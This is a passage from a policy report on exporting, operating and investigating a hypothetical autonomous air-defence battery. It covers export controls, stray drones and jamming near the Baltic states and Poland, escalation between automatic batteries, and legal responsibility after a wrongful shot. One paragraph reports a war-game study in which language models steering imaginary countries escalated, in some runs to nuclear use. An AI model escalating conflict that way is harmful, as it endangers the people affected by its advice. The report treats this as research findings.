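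Since September 2024, a US exemption has let approved companies and agencies in the three AUKUS countries trade many defence items without individual American licences, although some listed technologies are excluded. Each partner still has to judge whether a weapon traded under the exemption works.

### What Ukraine shares

Ukraine has combat recordings that no test range could produce. In March 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could train AI models on annotated images from combat drone flights, using a platform that does not give them direct access to Ukraine's sensitive databases. This keeps the positions of Ukrainian units secret. The arrangement resembles a sealed test with the roles reversed, because the owner of the data keeps it and the visitor brings the model.

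This arrangement limits what a partner can check. A company that cannot browse the images may be unable to count how many show ambulances or farm vehicles. The labels may also be wrong. If a drone pilot marked a burning truck as military and nobody reached it to check, the model will be trained on the pilot's guess as if it were correct. Before buying a classifier trained this way, State B should ask for the number of images of each kind of object, by season and camera, and the share of labels that a second person checked. Ukraine could probably release those figures without showing where anything was.

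State B would also still need trials over its own mountains, because the images show Ukrainian fields and the equipment used in that war.

### Export controls and the missing question

Sales to other states fall under export controls, most of which predate learned classifiers. Suppose the battery's interceptor carries a 1-kilogram warhead. It can fly 14.4 kilometres.

| Agreement | What brings a weapon under control | The battery's interceptor |
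|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014 | Belonging to one of eight categories of conventional arms | Probably outside the treaty's minimum definition of a missile, which starts at 25 kilometres and leaves out most surface-to-air missiles |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Strictest for a range of 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload | Far below the threshold |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996 | Appearing on a list of military or dual-use goods, software and technology | On the military list |

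The Arms Trade Treaty forbids an export if the seller knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases the seller must weigh the risk that the weapons will contribute to serious violations of humanitarian law. This test was written to address misconduct by buyers. It fits poorly when a system's classifier mistakes a light aircraft for a drone, because an honest mistake is usually not a serious violation. Some exporters also haven't joined the treaty, including the United States, which signed but never ratified it.

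Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a political understanding among 35 states, members should normally refuse to export systems above its strictest threshold. Large military drones can cross that threshold, which has frustrated American manufacturers. In 2020 the United States began to apply the rules less strictly to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour. In September 2025 the State Department said that it would review exports of advanced military drones much as it reviews exports of crewed combat aircraft. Both changes made large drones easier to sell, and neither depended on whether the drone could select its own targets. The Pentagon's autonomy directive does not address this either, because it leaves foreign sales to existing security and disclosure rules.

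Suppose State A sells the battery with automatic firing locked, so that an officer must approve every shot. A year later it sends a file that removes the lock. The battery can now fire without human approval, but the interceptor's range is still 14.4 kilometres and its warhead still weighs 1 kilogram, so a control based on range and payload would apply just as it did before.

The Wassenaar Arrangement comes closer, because its military list includes software specially designed for listed weapons, so State A might need a licence for the file. But the list has no separate entry for software that removes a person from the decision to fire, and an official might treat the file like a repair to the map display. The original licence may also cover updates in advance. Each of the 42 members decides for itself what to license.

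A buyer can also add autonomy without importing any weapon software. It could train its own classifier, or adapt a general-purpose vision program that anyone can download, and load it on a small drone it bought legally. The Wassenaar entry for civilian drones depends largely on how long they can fly and how much wind they can withstand, so a drone that flies for 25 minutes falls outside it whatever its software can do.

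Governments could license specific functions. State A's licence could permit a battery that waits for approval before firing, and require a new licence before anyone enabled automatic firing. To enforce this, State A might build the battery to accept only software that carries its digital signature. State B would then depend on State A for every software repair in wartime, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that militaries resist suppliers who keep that kind of control. A control on autonomous software in general would be even harder to write, because a program that helps a farmer's drone follow a tractor could also help a weapon follow a truck.

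### The paragraph on transfers that left the Geneva text

The Geneva experts nearly adopted a modest rule that covers sales. Under the December 2025 draft, states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring lethal autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. States could keep the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards.

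By 2 September 2026, Ukraine had asked whether the paragraph, then numbered 34, was meant to match the absolute bans in treaties on weapons of mass destruction and, if not, how far it reached. Australia could accept it only if later negotiators worked out the exceptions. The chair removed it on the morning of 3 September. According to a United Nations transcript, the reason was that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. The chair added that the matter could return in future negotiations.

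Austria, Brazil and Belgium immediately said they regretted the deletion. That afternoon the Philippines, New Zealand, Germany and Ireland did the same, Cuba and Chile voiced concern, and Sri Lanka said it remained cautious. Nearly all of them were still willing to work with the revised text. Germany said for the record that it considered these issues an integral part of any future negotiations. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript shows that a week later Austria was still complaining that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute.

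The paragraph would have changed less than this reaction suggests. It applied to weapons that "cannot be used" lawfully, and almost any weapon can be used lawfully somewhere, for example against a warship far from other shipping. Read literally, it would not have stopped State A from selling the invented battery to a government that planned to run it beside an airport. A rule that considered the buyer's likely use would have prohibited that sale, but states would have found it harder to agree on. Still, the paragraph would have given a seller's lawyers a reason to ask about lawful use before a sale, including in states that have not joined the Arms Trade Treaty.

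Armenia and India raised the separate problem of where weapons go after a sale. India proposed that states prevent the "diversion, theft or illicit acquisition" of these weapons, and the chair asked delegations to consider the proposal. Russia, which opposed much of the text, suggested restoring a 2019 passage that mentions proliferation and acquisition by terrorist groups. The Red Cross had warned in its August paper that buyers or armed groups might modify or misuse weapons designed to attack people, including outside armed conflict. These concerns arise even if the original sale was lawful.

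The question may come up again under the experts' new two-year mandate, which allows them to develop an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Until states reach an agreement, a buyer's protection depends mainly on national law and the contract.

### What a buyer should ask

According to a March 2026 briefing listed by UNODA (2026), SIPRI's researchers argue that states put their legal commitments into practice during procurement. Buyers also have the most influence at this stage, because the seller has not yet been paid. State A can withhold its source code and still answer every question below. If it will not supply test results for each condition or permit a local trial, State B should not let the battery fire by itself. If it will not share known failures even under strict secrecy, State B would be wise to buy something else.

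| What to ask for | An adequate answer | Signs of an inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Separate figures for each kind of weather, place and target, with the number of trials | One overall percentage, or "combat proven" with no count of misses |
| Known failures | A dated list that separates repaired faults from open ones | "None known", or a promise to discuss them after signature |
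| Training data | Counts by object, sensor, place and season | Only the total number of recordings |
| Legal review | The version that the seller's lawyers approved, and the conditions they set | "Fully compliant with international law", with no conditions |
| Local trial | Several months with the launcher disabled, on the buyer's own traffic | A demonstration at a site and with targets that the seller chose |
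| Logs | The buyer keeps a full copy, including dismissed alarms | Logs go only to the manufacturer, or the battery overwrites them after a few days |
| Updates | A list of every object whose label changed since the last approved version | "Minor improvements", or automatic installation |
| Resale and theft | A list of other users, and a duty to report lost equipment | The seller does not know where earlier batteries are |

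## Operating near neighbours and opponents

State B can write protections into its contract with State A, but its neighbours have no such contract. Since 2025, drones from the war between Russia and Ukraine have entered several European states that are not fighting in it. These drones mostly followed programmed routes and did not choose their own targets, so they are not autonomous defence systems. But any uncrewed aircraft can go off course as they did, and a battery like the hypothetical one has to deal with those that do.

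### How a drone ends up in the wrong country

A long-range drone normally gets its position from navigation satellites. When jamming blocks the signal, the software estimates the position from the last good fix, the compass heading, the airspeed and the time, a method called dead reckoning. An airspeed sensor cannot detect a wind that carries the whole drone sideways. A drone flying at 50 metres a second in an unmeasured crosswind of 5 metres a second drifts 30 kilometres off its route over 300 kilometres. A compass error of 3 degrees, uncorrected for 1,000 kilometres, puts it 52 kilometres off. Motion sensors help for only a few minutes. If a sensor overstates acceleration by b, the position error after t seconds is about ½bt², so a bias of 0.01 metres per second squared causes an error of 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes.

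A drone that strays tens of kilometres off course can enter another country. According to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026), some of Ukraine's targets in March 2026 lay up to 1,000 kilometres from its territory. One of them, the Russian port of Ust-Luga, is less than 50 kilometres from Estonia's Auvere power station.

False satellite signals can cause larger errors, because the autopilot steers to correct a mistake that does not exist. If the receiver on a drone bound for Ust-Luga reports a position 30 kilometres too far east, the drone flies 30 kilometres too far west, which could take it into Estonia.

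What a drone does after losing the signal depends on the fallback rule its makers chose.

| Fallback rule | What the drone does | Risk to a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Fly on by dead reckoning | Continues with a growing error | It may crash or explode in the wrong country |
| Turn back | Flies home with the same errors | It may cross a border on the way |
| Circle until the signal returns | Drifts 18 kilometres an hour in a wind of 5 metres a second | It comes down wherever it runs out of fuel |
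| Land at once | Comes down near the jammer | Small if the drone is far from the border, though its warhead may still be live |
| Destroy itself | Scatters debris | Small over fields, larger over a town |

A safer rule would account for how wrong the drone's estimate of its position might be. If wind could add an error of 5 metres a second, a drone 20 kilometres from a neighbour's border might cross it after 67 minutes, and could turn away or destroy itself before then. An attacking army has little reason to adopt this rule, since some of the drones it gave up would have reached their targets.

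### Poland, September 2025

On the night of 9 September 2025, more than 30 Russian Gerberas, light drones that often serve as decoys, entered Poland. Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026) reports that, according to military prosecutors, they took off from mobile launchers in three Russian regions and in occupied Ukraine, and several crossed Belarus. The first entered at about 23.30 and the last at about 6.30 the next morning. People found wreckage in 27 places, one of them 300 kilometres from the Belarusian border. Officials first counted 19 violations, then 21.

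The prosecutors closed the case in October 2026 because they could not identify who had ordered the flights. Their findings on the motive are secret, but the newspaper has information that they lean towards a deliberate test of Polish procedures, which would also have made NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. American officials had doubted that Poland was the target, according to the Ukrainian news site ZAXID.NET in *У російських дронах, які залетіли в Польщу, виявили польські SIM-карти* (2026).

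The number of drones does not show whether the flights into Poland were deliberate. Thirty separate navigation failures in one night would be very unlikely, but one Ukrainian jammer could have pushed a whole group off course. Some of the drones carried SIM cards from Polish mobile operators, which suggests that somebody had prepared them to use Polish networks. But according to a Ukrainian site, Polish and Lithuanian SIM cards had already been found in Russian drones two months earlier, so the cards do not show that the planners meant these flights for Poland.

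Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which a member can do when it thinks its security is under threat. FIIA, a Finnish research institute, lists Polish F-16s, Dutch F-35s, German Patriots and an Italian radar aircraft among the forces that responded to the drones, and notes that some drones still got through. Two days later NATO announced a new air defence mission, Eastern Sentry, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*.

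The defence also did damage when a missile from a Dutch F-35 wrecked a house in the village of Wyryki. Other missiles missed their targets and hit a farm plot and a wood. Most of the drones were unarmed, so the interceptors may have endangered people on the ground more than the drones did that night, though nobody could have known that in advance.

### The Baltic states and Finland, 2026

The 2026 strays were mostly Ukrainian drones attacking ports and refineries in north-western Russia.

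| Incident | Whose drone | What is known about the cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, 23–25 March: one in each | Ukrainian | Unproved. Officials suspect Russian jamming or false signals | No interceptions, talks with Kyiv |
| Finland, 29 March: two near Kouvola | At least one Ukrainian | Unproved | Higher readiness, fighters in the air during large raids |
| Latvia, 7 May: several | Ukrainian, as Kyiv later confirmed | Unproved. Ukraine blames Russian interference | Defence minister and prime minister resigned |
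| Estonia, 19 May: one | Ukrainian | Unproved | A Romanian fighter shot it down |
| Baltic states, 11 November: at least four | Ukrainian, in Estonia's case | Unproved | NATO jets in the air, public told to shelter |

In ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026), the Estonian defence minister, Martin Herem, says 39 Ukrainian drones entered Estonia's airspace on 12 separate days and six of them came down. He lists wrong settings, technical faults and Russian air defence as possible causes, but says nobody can explain why the drone of 11 November flew over Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia. Thousands of drones attacked nearby Russian targets in the same period. If there were at least 2,000, fewer than 2 per cent strayed into Estonia.

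Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia redirects the drones on purpose, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026), and Lithuania's foreign minister agrees. This is possible, because a false signal that shifts one drone westwards shifts every drone that receives it. But an operator who only wanted the drones to miss the port could send the same signal. Wreckage can show who built a drone and perhaps which route its programmers chose, but not what a jammer's operator intended.

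Governments therefore had to respond without knowing the cause. Finland's air force commander said that fighters take off whenever a raid looks large, according to Ta Nea's *Συναγερμός σε Εσθονία και Λετονία* (2026). Police found that one drone had carried an unexploded warhead. Estonia has been reluctant to shoot at drones. Military Times quotes Estonia's commander saying that his forces cannot engage them if there is "even the slightest risk" of effects on Russian territory.

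On 1 September 2026 a drone flew towards the Estonian border city of Narva. Estonia activated its ground-based air defence and Turkish fighters took off, but nobody fired, and the drone turned back before reaching the border (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). A battery that fired at anything heading for the border might have shot at it over Russia.

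Nobody died in these incidents in the first months of the year, according to WTOP's *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026), but stray drones in May brought down Latvia's government. Latvia had failed to stop the drones but had not sent them. Russia's foreign intelligence service then claimed, without evidence, that Ukraine was launching drones from Latvia, and said it knew where Latvia's "decision-making centers" were.

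### What jamming does to airliners

Jamming against drones also affects airliners from states with no part in the war. In April 2024 two Finnair flights to the Estonian city of Tartu turned back because interference blocked the satellite signal that the airport's landing procedure required. Finnair suspended the route for a month while the airport arranged a procedure that used ground equipment. At cruising height, pilots can usually navigate by other means. False signals are more dangerous than jamming, because they can set off warnings about high ground that isn't there, and crews may learn to ignore such warnings.

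On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines jet approached Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. The crew reported losing satellite navigation. Russian air-defence fire then damaged the aircraft, which crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. President Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian missiles had exploded near the plane.

Interference could cause a similar mistake at the invented battery. Many aircraft broadcast a position they get from satellites. False satellite signals could send the harmless pilot of a light aircraft towards the battery and also corrupt the position the aircraft broadcasts. An operator who saw that the broadcast did not match the radar track might then suspect a trick, although the broadcast would normally be some evidence that the aircraft was harmless.

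### The chance of at least one wrongful shot

Suppose that 500 of the harmless objects the battery classifies in a year are drones and light aircraft from the hostile state, some on permitted flights and others off course. If p is the false alarm rate and the battery fires at every false alarm, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is

1 − (1 − p)^500

The table also shows what happens if crews stop some of the wrong shots, using the invented rates of 20 per cent for State A's trusting crews and 80 per cent for State B's sceptical ones.

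| False alarm rate | Wrong shots the crew stops | Chance of at least one in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 33% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | None | 5% | 39% |

A classifier ten times better cuts the yearly risk to 5 per cent, but the risk over ten years is back at 39 per cent. Ten such batteries along the border would together carry the same risk in one year.

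The formula assumes that every object has the same chance of causing a false alarm and that one error does not make another more likely. If all 500 objects were instead the same model of survey drone, and there were a 0.1 per cent chance that the classifier always mistook that model for an attack drone and otherwise never did, the chance of any wrongful shot would fall from 39 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But if the error did occur, the battery would keep firing at these drones until the crew stopped it or it had used its six interceptors. Bad weather or false navigation signals can also cause groups of errors.

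The 0.1 per cent rate may also be wrong for the hostile state's aircraft, because the allies measured it mostly on their own traffic. If those aircraft look less familiar and their true rate is 0.5 per cent, the chance of an incident in a year is 92 per cent. A hostile government that wanted an incident could raise that chance further by sending harmless drones that resemble attack drones.

### How two batteries can provoke each other

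Suppose the hostile state's own automatic battery, 3 kilometres behind the border, fires at anything that comes within 5 kilometres of the border from State B's side. State B's battery mistakes a stray survey drone for an attacker and launches an interceptor, which misses and flies on towards the border at 80 metres a second.

After 88 seconds the allied interceptor is 5 kilometres from the border, and the hostile battery fires at it. Twenty-two seconds later, the timer destroys the allied interceptor, leaving the hostile one without a target. If the hostile interceptor has no timer, it flies on into State B and comes within 5 kilometres of the allied battery 125 seconds after its launch. It is small, low and fast, it is heading for the defended strip, and it does not answer the identity check. If its wingspan is also over a metre, it fits the allies' written description of a target exactly,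 so their battery fires again, this time correctly.

The whole exchange takes about three and a half minutes. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) distinguishes accidental escalation, which starts from an unplanned event, from inadvertent escalation, in which a planned action has unanticipated effects. The first launch here is an accident. The second is inadvertent escalation, because the hostile battery did what its designers intended. Some analysts fear that such exchanges could grow into "flash wars", a term that CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses.

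In this example, either crew could end the exchange. The allied officer can destroy the first interceptor as soon as it misses, but it would be better for the interceptor to destroy itself automatically. The exchange would end even if only one side adopted this rule.

### Why neither side can tell an error from an order

A launch caused by a software fault looks the same on an opponent's radar as one ordered by a general. The opposing commander can therefore infer almost nothing about intent from a single launch, and will judge it by what they already believed. A commander who expects an invasion will probably interpret the launch as the start of one.

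A second wrongful shot can make matters worse by making an error look deliberate. With 500 harmless objects a year and a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, independent errors would produce two wrongful shots on the same day about once in 2,900 years. A bad software update could also cause two in a day, but a commander who lost both drones could not see the other side's update history, and could reasonably rule out chance and conclude that the shots were deliberate.

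Misreadings of this kind have happened without autonomous weapons. CNAS recounts that in 1964 bad weather and false radar returns convinced American forces that North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked them in the Gulf of Tonkin. The attack appears to have been imaginary, but it helped bring the United States directly into the Vietnam War. CNAS also notes that few major wars have begun by accident, so a wrongful shot is much more likely to cause a crisis than a war.

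Identifying a drone does not prove who sent it either. Poland's defence minister has warned that Russia holds many captured Ukrainian drones and could fly them into Poland under a false flag, according to Fakti.bg's *Poland drops case of drones with Polish SIM cards*.

### What war games have found

RAND, an American research institute, reported in 2020 on a war game in which players commanded forces with autonomous systems. Players could choose how autonomously their systems operated, and they used this choice to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

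This was one game, so it shows that such an escalation can happen but not how likely it is. The players' signalling may also be hard to reproduce in a real crisis. According to CNAS, other states cannot readily verify whether a system is under remote control or acting by itself. If State B switched its battery to automatic fire as a warning, the hostile state might not notice until the battery fired.

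CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop exercise about a South China Sea crisis in which the United States and China both deployed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft and vessels. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the expert players favoured safety rules for the American side even if China rejected them, or agreed to them and then broke them. Their opinion was informed by playing through a scenario, but the exercise did not measure how many clashes the rules would prevent.

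Newer games replace the players with language models. Stanford HAI, a university institute, published a brief on one that tested five off-the-shelf models. In each run, eight imaginary countries, all controlled by the same model, chose military and diplomatic actions over 14 turns. All five models escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in some runs countries ended up using nuclear weapons. The worst results came from the only model not trained on human feedback, a technique for making models follow people's instructions and preferences.

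These results hardly apply to the invented battery, because its classifier sorts flying objects into types and has no policy towards the hostile state. The simulation is more relevant to a headquarters that asks a language model how to respond after the battery has shot something down. But the models tested are several generations old, and the crises involved invented countries with no lives at stake. A staff planning to use a current model would need to test it repeatedly on the kinds of crisis the staff might face.

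### The case that machines calm a crisis

A government has less reason to retaliate when it loses a machine, because no crew has been killed or captured. Lin-Greenberg (2022) calls this "remote-controlled restraint" in *Wargame of Drones*. Russia took no observable action when Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, but after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

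Two incidents could differ for many reasons, so Lin-Greenberg also ran war games in which groups of national security professionals had to respond to the shooting down of an American aircraft. Some groups, chosen at random, learned that the aircraft had a crew and others that it was a drone. The games, and a survey experiment with military officers, supported the theory that leaders respond with more restraint to the loss of a drone. Because the games differed only in whether the aircraft had a crew, they provide better evidence about the effect of a crew than RAND's single game could.

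The restraint states have shown over downed drones is reassuring if the hypothetical battery shoots down the hostile state's drones, but not if it wrongly shoots down a light aircraft or helicopter and kills people. Even with drones, that restraint has limits. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard, but he also said that he had called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due.

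Low stakes may also encourage governments to send more drones into dangerous places. If losing a drone is a tenth as likely to cause a crisis as losing a crewed aircraft, but a state flies ten times as many drones and loses them at the same rate, the overall risk of a crisis is the same. Lin-Greenberg's games begin after the loss, so they cannot measure how many more aircraft would be lost.

### Rules that opponents could keep

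Keeping aircraft apart can reduce wrongful engagements without better software. If the hostile state kept its drones and light aircraft 5 kilometres back from the border, so that 50 a year came near the battery instead of 500, the chance of a wrongful engagement would fall from 39 to 5 per cent, the same gain as from a classifier ten times better. Each side could check the zone by radar, and the allied battery's radar reaches 8 kilometres beyond the border. However, farmers could no longer fly drones or light aircraft over their fields in the zone, and stray drones could still enter it.

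Estonia and Russia already seem to have an informal rule. Herem says each refrains from firing in the other's direction. The rule lowers the risk of a clash, but it also helps drones flying along the border get through.

A hotline can work even between unfriendly states. On the night of the 2025 incursion, Belarus warned Poland that drones were heading its way. But in the example, the two batteries completed their exchange in three and a half minutes, which leaves people little time to call, so a call would more likely prevent the next exchange than stop the first. The other side must also believe the caller. State B could offer to turn off the battery's radar for an hour, which the hostile state's receivers could confirm, though an attacker might take advantage of that hour. CNAS adds that China has tended to treat military links with the United States as a reward for good behaviour, so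 it may close the line when both sides need it most.

Advance notice would help with planned events. The allies could announce test launches a day ahead, and a state that jams satellite signals could publish the areas and hours so that airlines could plan around them. Neither side would announce a real attack. Markings are of little use on small drones, which look like dots until they are close. A drone can broadcast its identity by radio, which works at longer range, but an enemy can copy the signal, and an army will switch it off before a strike.

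The best-known model for a wider agreement is the Incidents at Sea accord, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their navies. It relied on existing rules for preventing collisions and on established radio signals. CNAS finds that it reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them. Soviet warships were still deliberately shouldering American ships in the 1980s.

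CNAS recommends a similar approach to uncrewed systems, limited to conduct that the other side can observe, such as position, speed, lights and broadcasts. For the invented border, the two sides could agree on the 5-kilometre zone, on a signal that a drone is out of control, and on a ban on flying armed drones towards each other's batteries. They could not usefully agree that a person will approve every shot, because neither could see whether the other complied. CNAS also recommends that states avoid blinding each other's navigation sensors. Russia is unlikely to accept that while Ukraine attacks its ports, because the jamming is part of its defence.

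Such restraints can limit the harm even when they fail to prevent a clash. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their disputed border in 2020 with fists and clubs, because earlier agreements restricted weapons there. Soldiers still died, and both governments have trusted the agreements less since. CNAS's proposal would let either side suspend most of the rules at any time, so those rules might not apply in a crisis.

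The allies can adopt some of these measures without waiting for an agreement. They can set interceptors to self-destruct after a miss, announce that none will fly within 2 kilometres of the border, and publish a telephone number that an officer answers at all hours. Thomas Shugart, who wrote the CNAS study, told Breaking Defense that the United States would probably give up little by doing so, because it would programme its systems that way in any case. The hostile state might not reciprocate, but its commander would have one more reason to treat a stray interceptor as a mistake.

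## Investigating an incident and assigning responsibility

A commander who accepts that a shot across the border was a mistake will still want to know what went wrong, and so will the families of anyone it killed. States A and B can tell them only if the battery recorded enough before the shot and whoever holds the records hands them over.

Suppose the invented battery shoots down a light aircraft from a neighbouring state on a clear evening in peacetime, killing the pilot and a passenger. The aircraft had a wingspan of 9 metres and was 4.5 kilometres away, but the radar measured its distance as 1.5 kilometres. The battery works out an object's width from its apparent size and its distance, so it calculated a width of 3 metres. That is within the envelope's limits for a drone and below the 5 metres at which the monitor blocks a launch.

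### From the logs to a cause

The duty officer should stop all automatic firing and keep new data from overwriting the old. Engineers from both allies then copy the logs and compute a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. If each ally keeps the codes, neither can edit its copy without the other noticing.

Investigators next reconstruct what the sensors measured. A log entry such as "drone, 3 metres wide, score 0.94" records only the system's mistaken classification, so they need the raw radar echoes and camera pictures. A 100-second uncompressed black-and-white video takes up about 5 gigabytes, so a year's recordings of all 10,000 objects would fill about 52 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. Investigators also compare the battery's records with air traffic radar and the position of the wreckage, which requires accurate clocks.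 A light aircraft flies 120 metres in two seconds, so a two-second difference between clocks can make one aircraft look like two.

They then rerun the software version in use that evening, with the same threshold, map and firing rules. If the recordings again produce a score of 0.94, the engineers can change one input at a time. If they enter the true distance and the software calculates 9 metres and does not fire, the launch depended on the wrong distance, although the classifier had also mistaken the shape of an aircraft for that of a drone. If the rerun gives a different score, either the log left something out or the hardware malfunctioned. The rerun should use the same kind of computer as the battery, since rounding differences can move a score near the threshold across it.

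The investigators still have to explain why the radar was wrong and why nobody stopped the shot.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | That evening the radar also put a fixed mast at a third of its true distance | The maintenance crew and the manufacturer |
| Foreseeable limitation | The radar was in working order, and earlier trials had shown the same error near hillsides | Whoever approved the battery despite those trials |
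| Operator error | The screen showed a cockpit, and the officer had 20 seconds to destroy the interceptor | The officer and whoever trained the officer |
| Enemy action | Only this aircraft's echo was wrong, and a nearby receiver recorded a false radar signal | The enemy, and anyone who knew of the weakness and left it open |

Several causes can combine, as they did when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003. Investigators who stop at the first cause they find will tend to blame the officer, who was the last person able to intervene.

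Bill Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, drew up questions for the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab school strike that would also suit this case. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026) asks whether a malfunction or enemy action diverted the weapon, what information the planners had, and which sources they failed to consult. He insists that investigators judge people by the information available to them at the time. The log must therefore include what the officer's screen displayed, second by second, as well as what the software calculated.

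### Who holds the evidence

In this example, State A's manufacturer has the source code, the old software versions and the training recordings. The battery and its logs are in State B, whose police have the wreckage. The neighbour has the flight plan and the aircraft's maintenance history. Any of them could block the inquiry by withholding its evidence, and the manufacturer might no longer exist.

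The allies should settle this in the contract. The manufacturer should keep every software version it releases, along with a computer that can run it, while the battery is in service and for some years afterwards. It should also deposit a copy with a third party that both allies trust. State B should have its own copy of the logs and the right to rerun the software under the conditions of a sealed test. If State A can refuse a rerun after an accident, State B's lawyers should treat that as a serious defect in the purchase.

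Civil aviation offers a model. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the state where an accident happens leads the inquiry, and the states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative. The inquiry's purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. Witnesses may therefore speak more freely, but victims' families also need an inquiry that can assign blame. Boothby suggests pausing a general inquiry if evidence of crimes emerges, to avoid harming a prosecution.

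The GGE on LAWS asked for less in its December 2025 draft, which would have required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may violate humanitarian law. Because the mechanisms would be internal, the victim's government would have no part in them, and the limit to humanitarian law could exclude a peacetime accident like this one. Boothby wants an inquiry to be independent, which he takes to exclude anyone potentially implicated. At the battery, that would rule out both the crew and the officers who chose the threshold.

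### When a state is responsible

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules of state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, and it must then make full reparation. Attribution is easy to establish here. Armed forces are organs of their state, so their conduct is attributable to it even when they exceed their orders. A launch by a battery they operate is their conduct whether a person or a program triggered it.

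Whether a state has broken the law depends on which rule applies. In peacetime, the Chicago Convention bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and State B's honest belief that it was firing at a drone would be a weak defence. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake in war breaches the rule of distinction. The duty to take precautions requires only what is feasible, so a state that checked properly and still hit a civilian may have broken no rule. The same launch, with the same software error, could therefore be unlawful in peacetime and lawful in war.

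If State B's officer was on duty, the shot is State B's act. State A could share responsibility for assisting it, but only if State A knew of the circumstances that made the act wrongful. This discourages sellers from looking for faults, because a seller that never looked for the radar fault is harder to hold responsible than one that found it and kept quiet. A contract can correct this by requiring State A to search for faults and report them.

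### When a person is guilty

*The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) points out that not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The prosecutor must normally prove intent and knowledge, and a mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge.

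Nobody at the battery had that intent. The officer believed the screen, the engineer who set the threshold at 0.9 knew some errors would follow but did not want this one, and the minister who approved the purchase had never heard of the aircraft. In an ordinary shooting, a court can infer what the gunman intended from where he pointed the gun. Here a program chose the target, so that choice reveals little about anyone's state of mind.

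Recklessness, or consciously taking an unjustified risk, is easier to prove than intent. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it as sufficient for convictions over attacks on civilians, while the ICC's general rule seems stricter. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), legal researcher Marta Bo says that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if State B's commander had left the battery on automatic fire after reading a report that the radar misjudged distances. Many countries also punish negligent killing under ordinary criminal or military law, without requiring proof of intent.

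Bo also thinks AI could hamper an investigation and mentions tamper-resistant audit trails as one remedy. Such a trail can show that nobody changed an entry later, but not that the entry was true or that the system recorded everything that mattered.

### The responsibility gap

Two philosophers have argued that machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible at all. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, in *The Responsibility Gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

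1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it.
2. Some learning machines change their own rules while they operate.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can then fully predict or control what such a machine does.
4. So for some of the harm it causes, nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007):

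1. States may fight a war only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it.
2. For a death caused by a highly autonomous weapon, the candidates are its programmers, the commander who sent it and the machine.
3. The programmers are not to blame if they gave warning of its limits, because the weapon's choices go beyond their instructions.
4. The commander is not to blame for choices that the commander could neither predict nor control.
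5. The machine cannot answer for anything, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. States should therefore not use such weapons.

Matthias's second premise does not fit the battery, because its classifier stays fixed between updates. A weaker version fits, because the engineers who trained the classifier cannot state the rule it learned. Sparrow was writing about far more capable machines, which choose for their own reasons. The battery has no reasons, but its commander still cannot predict which aircraft it will mistake for a drone, so premise 4 is the one to examine.

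### Four replies

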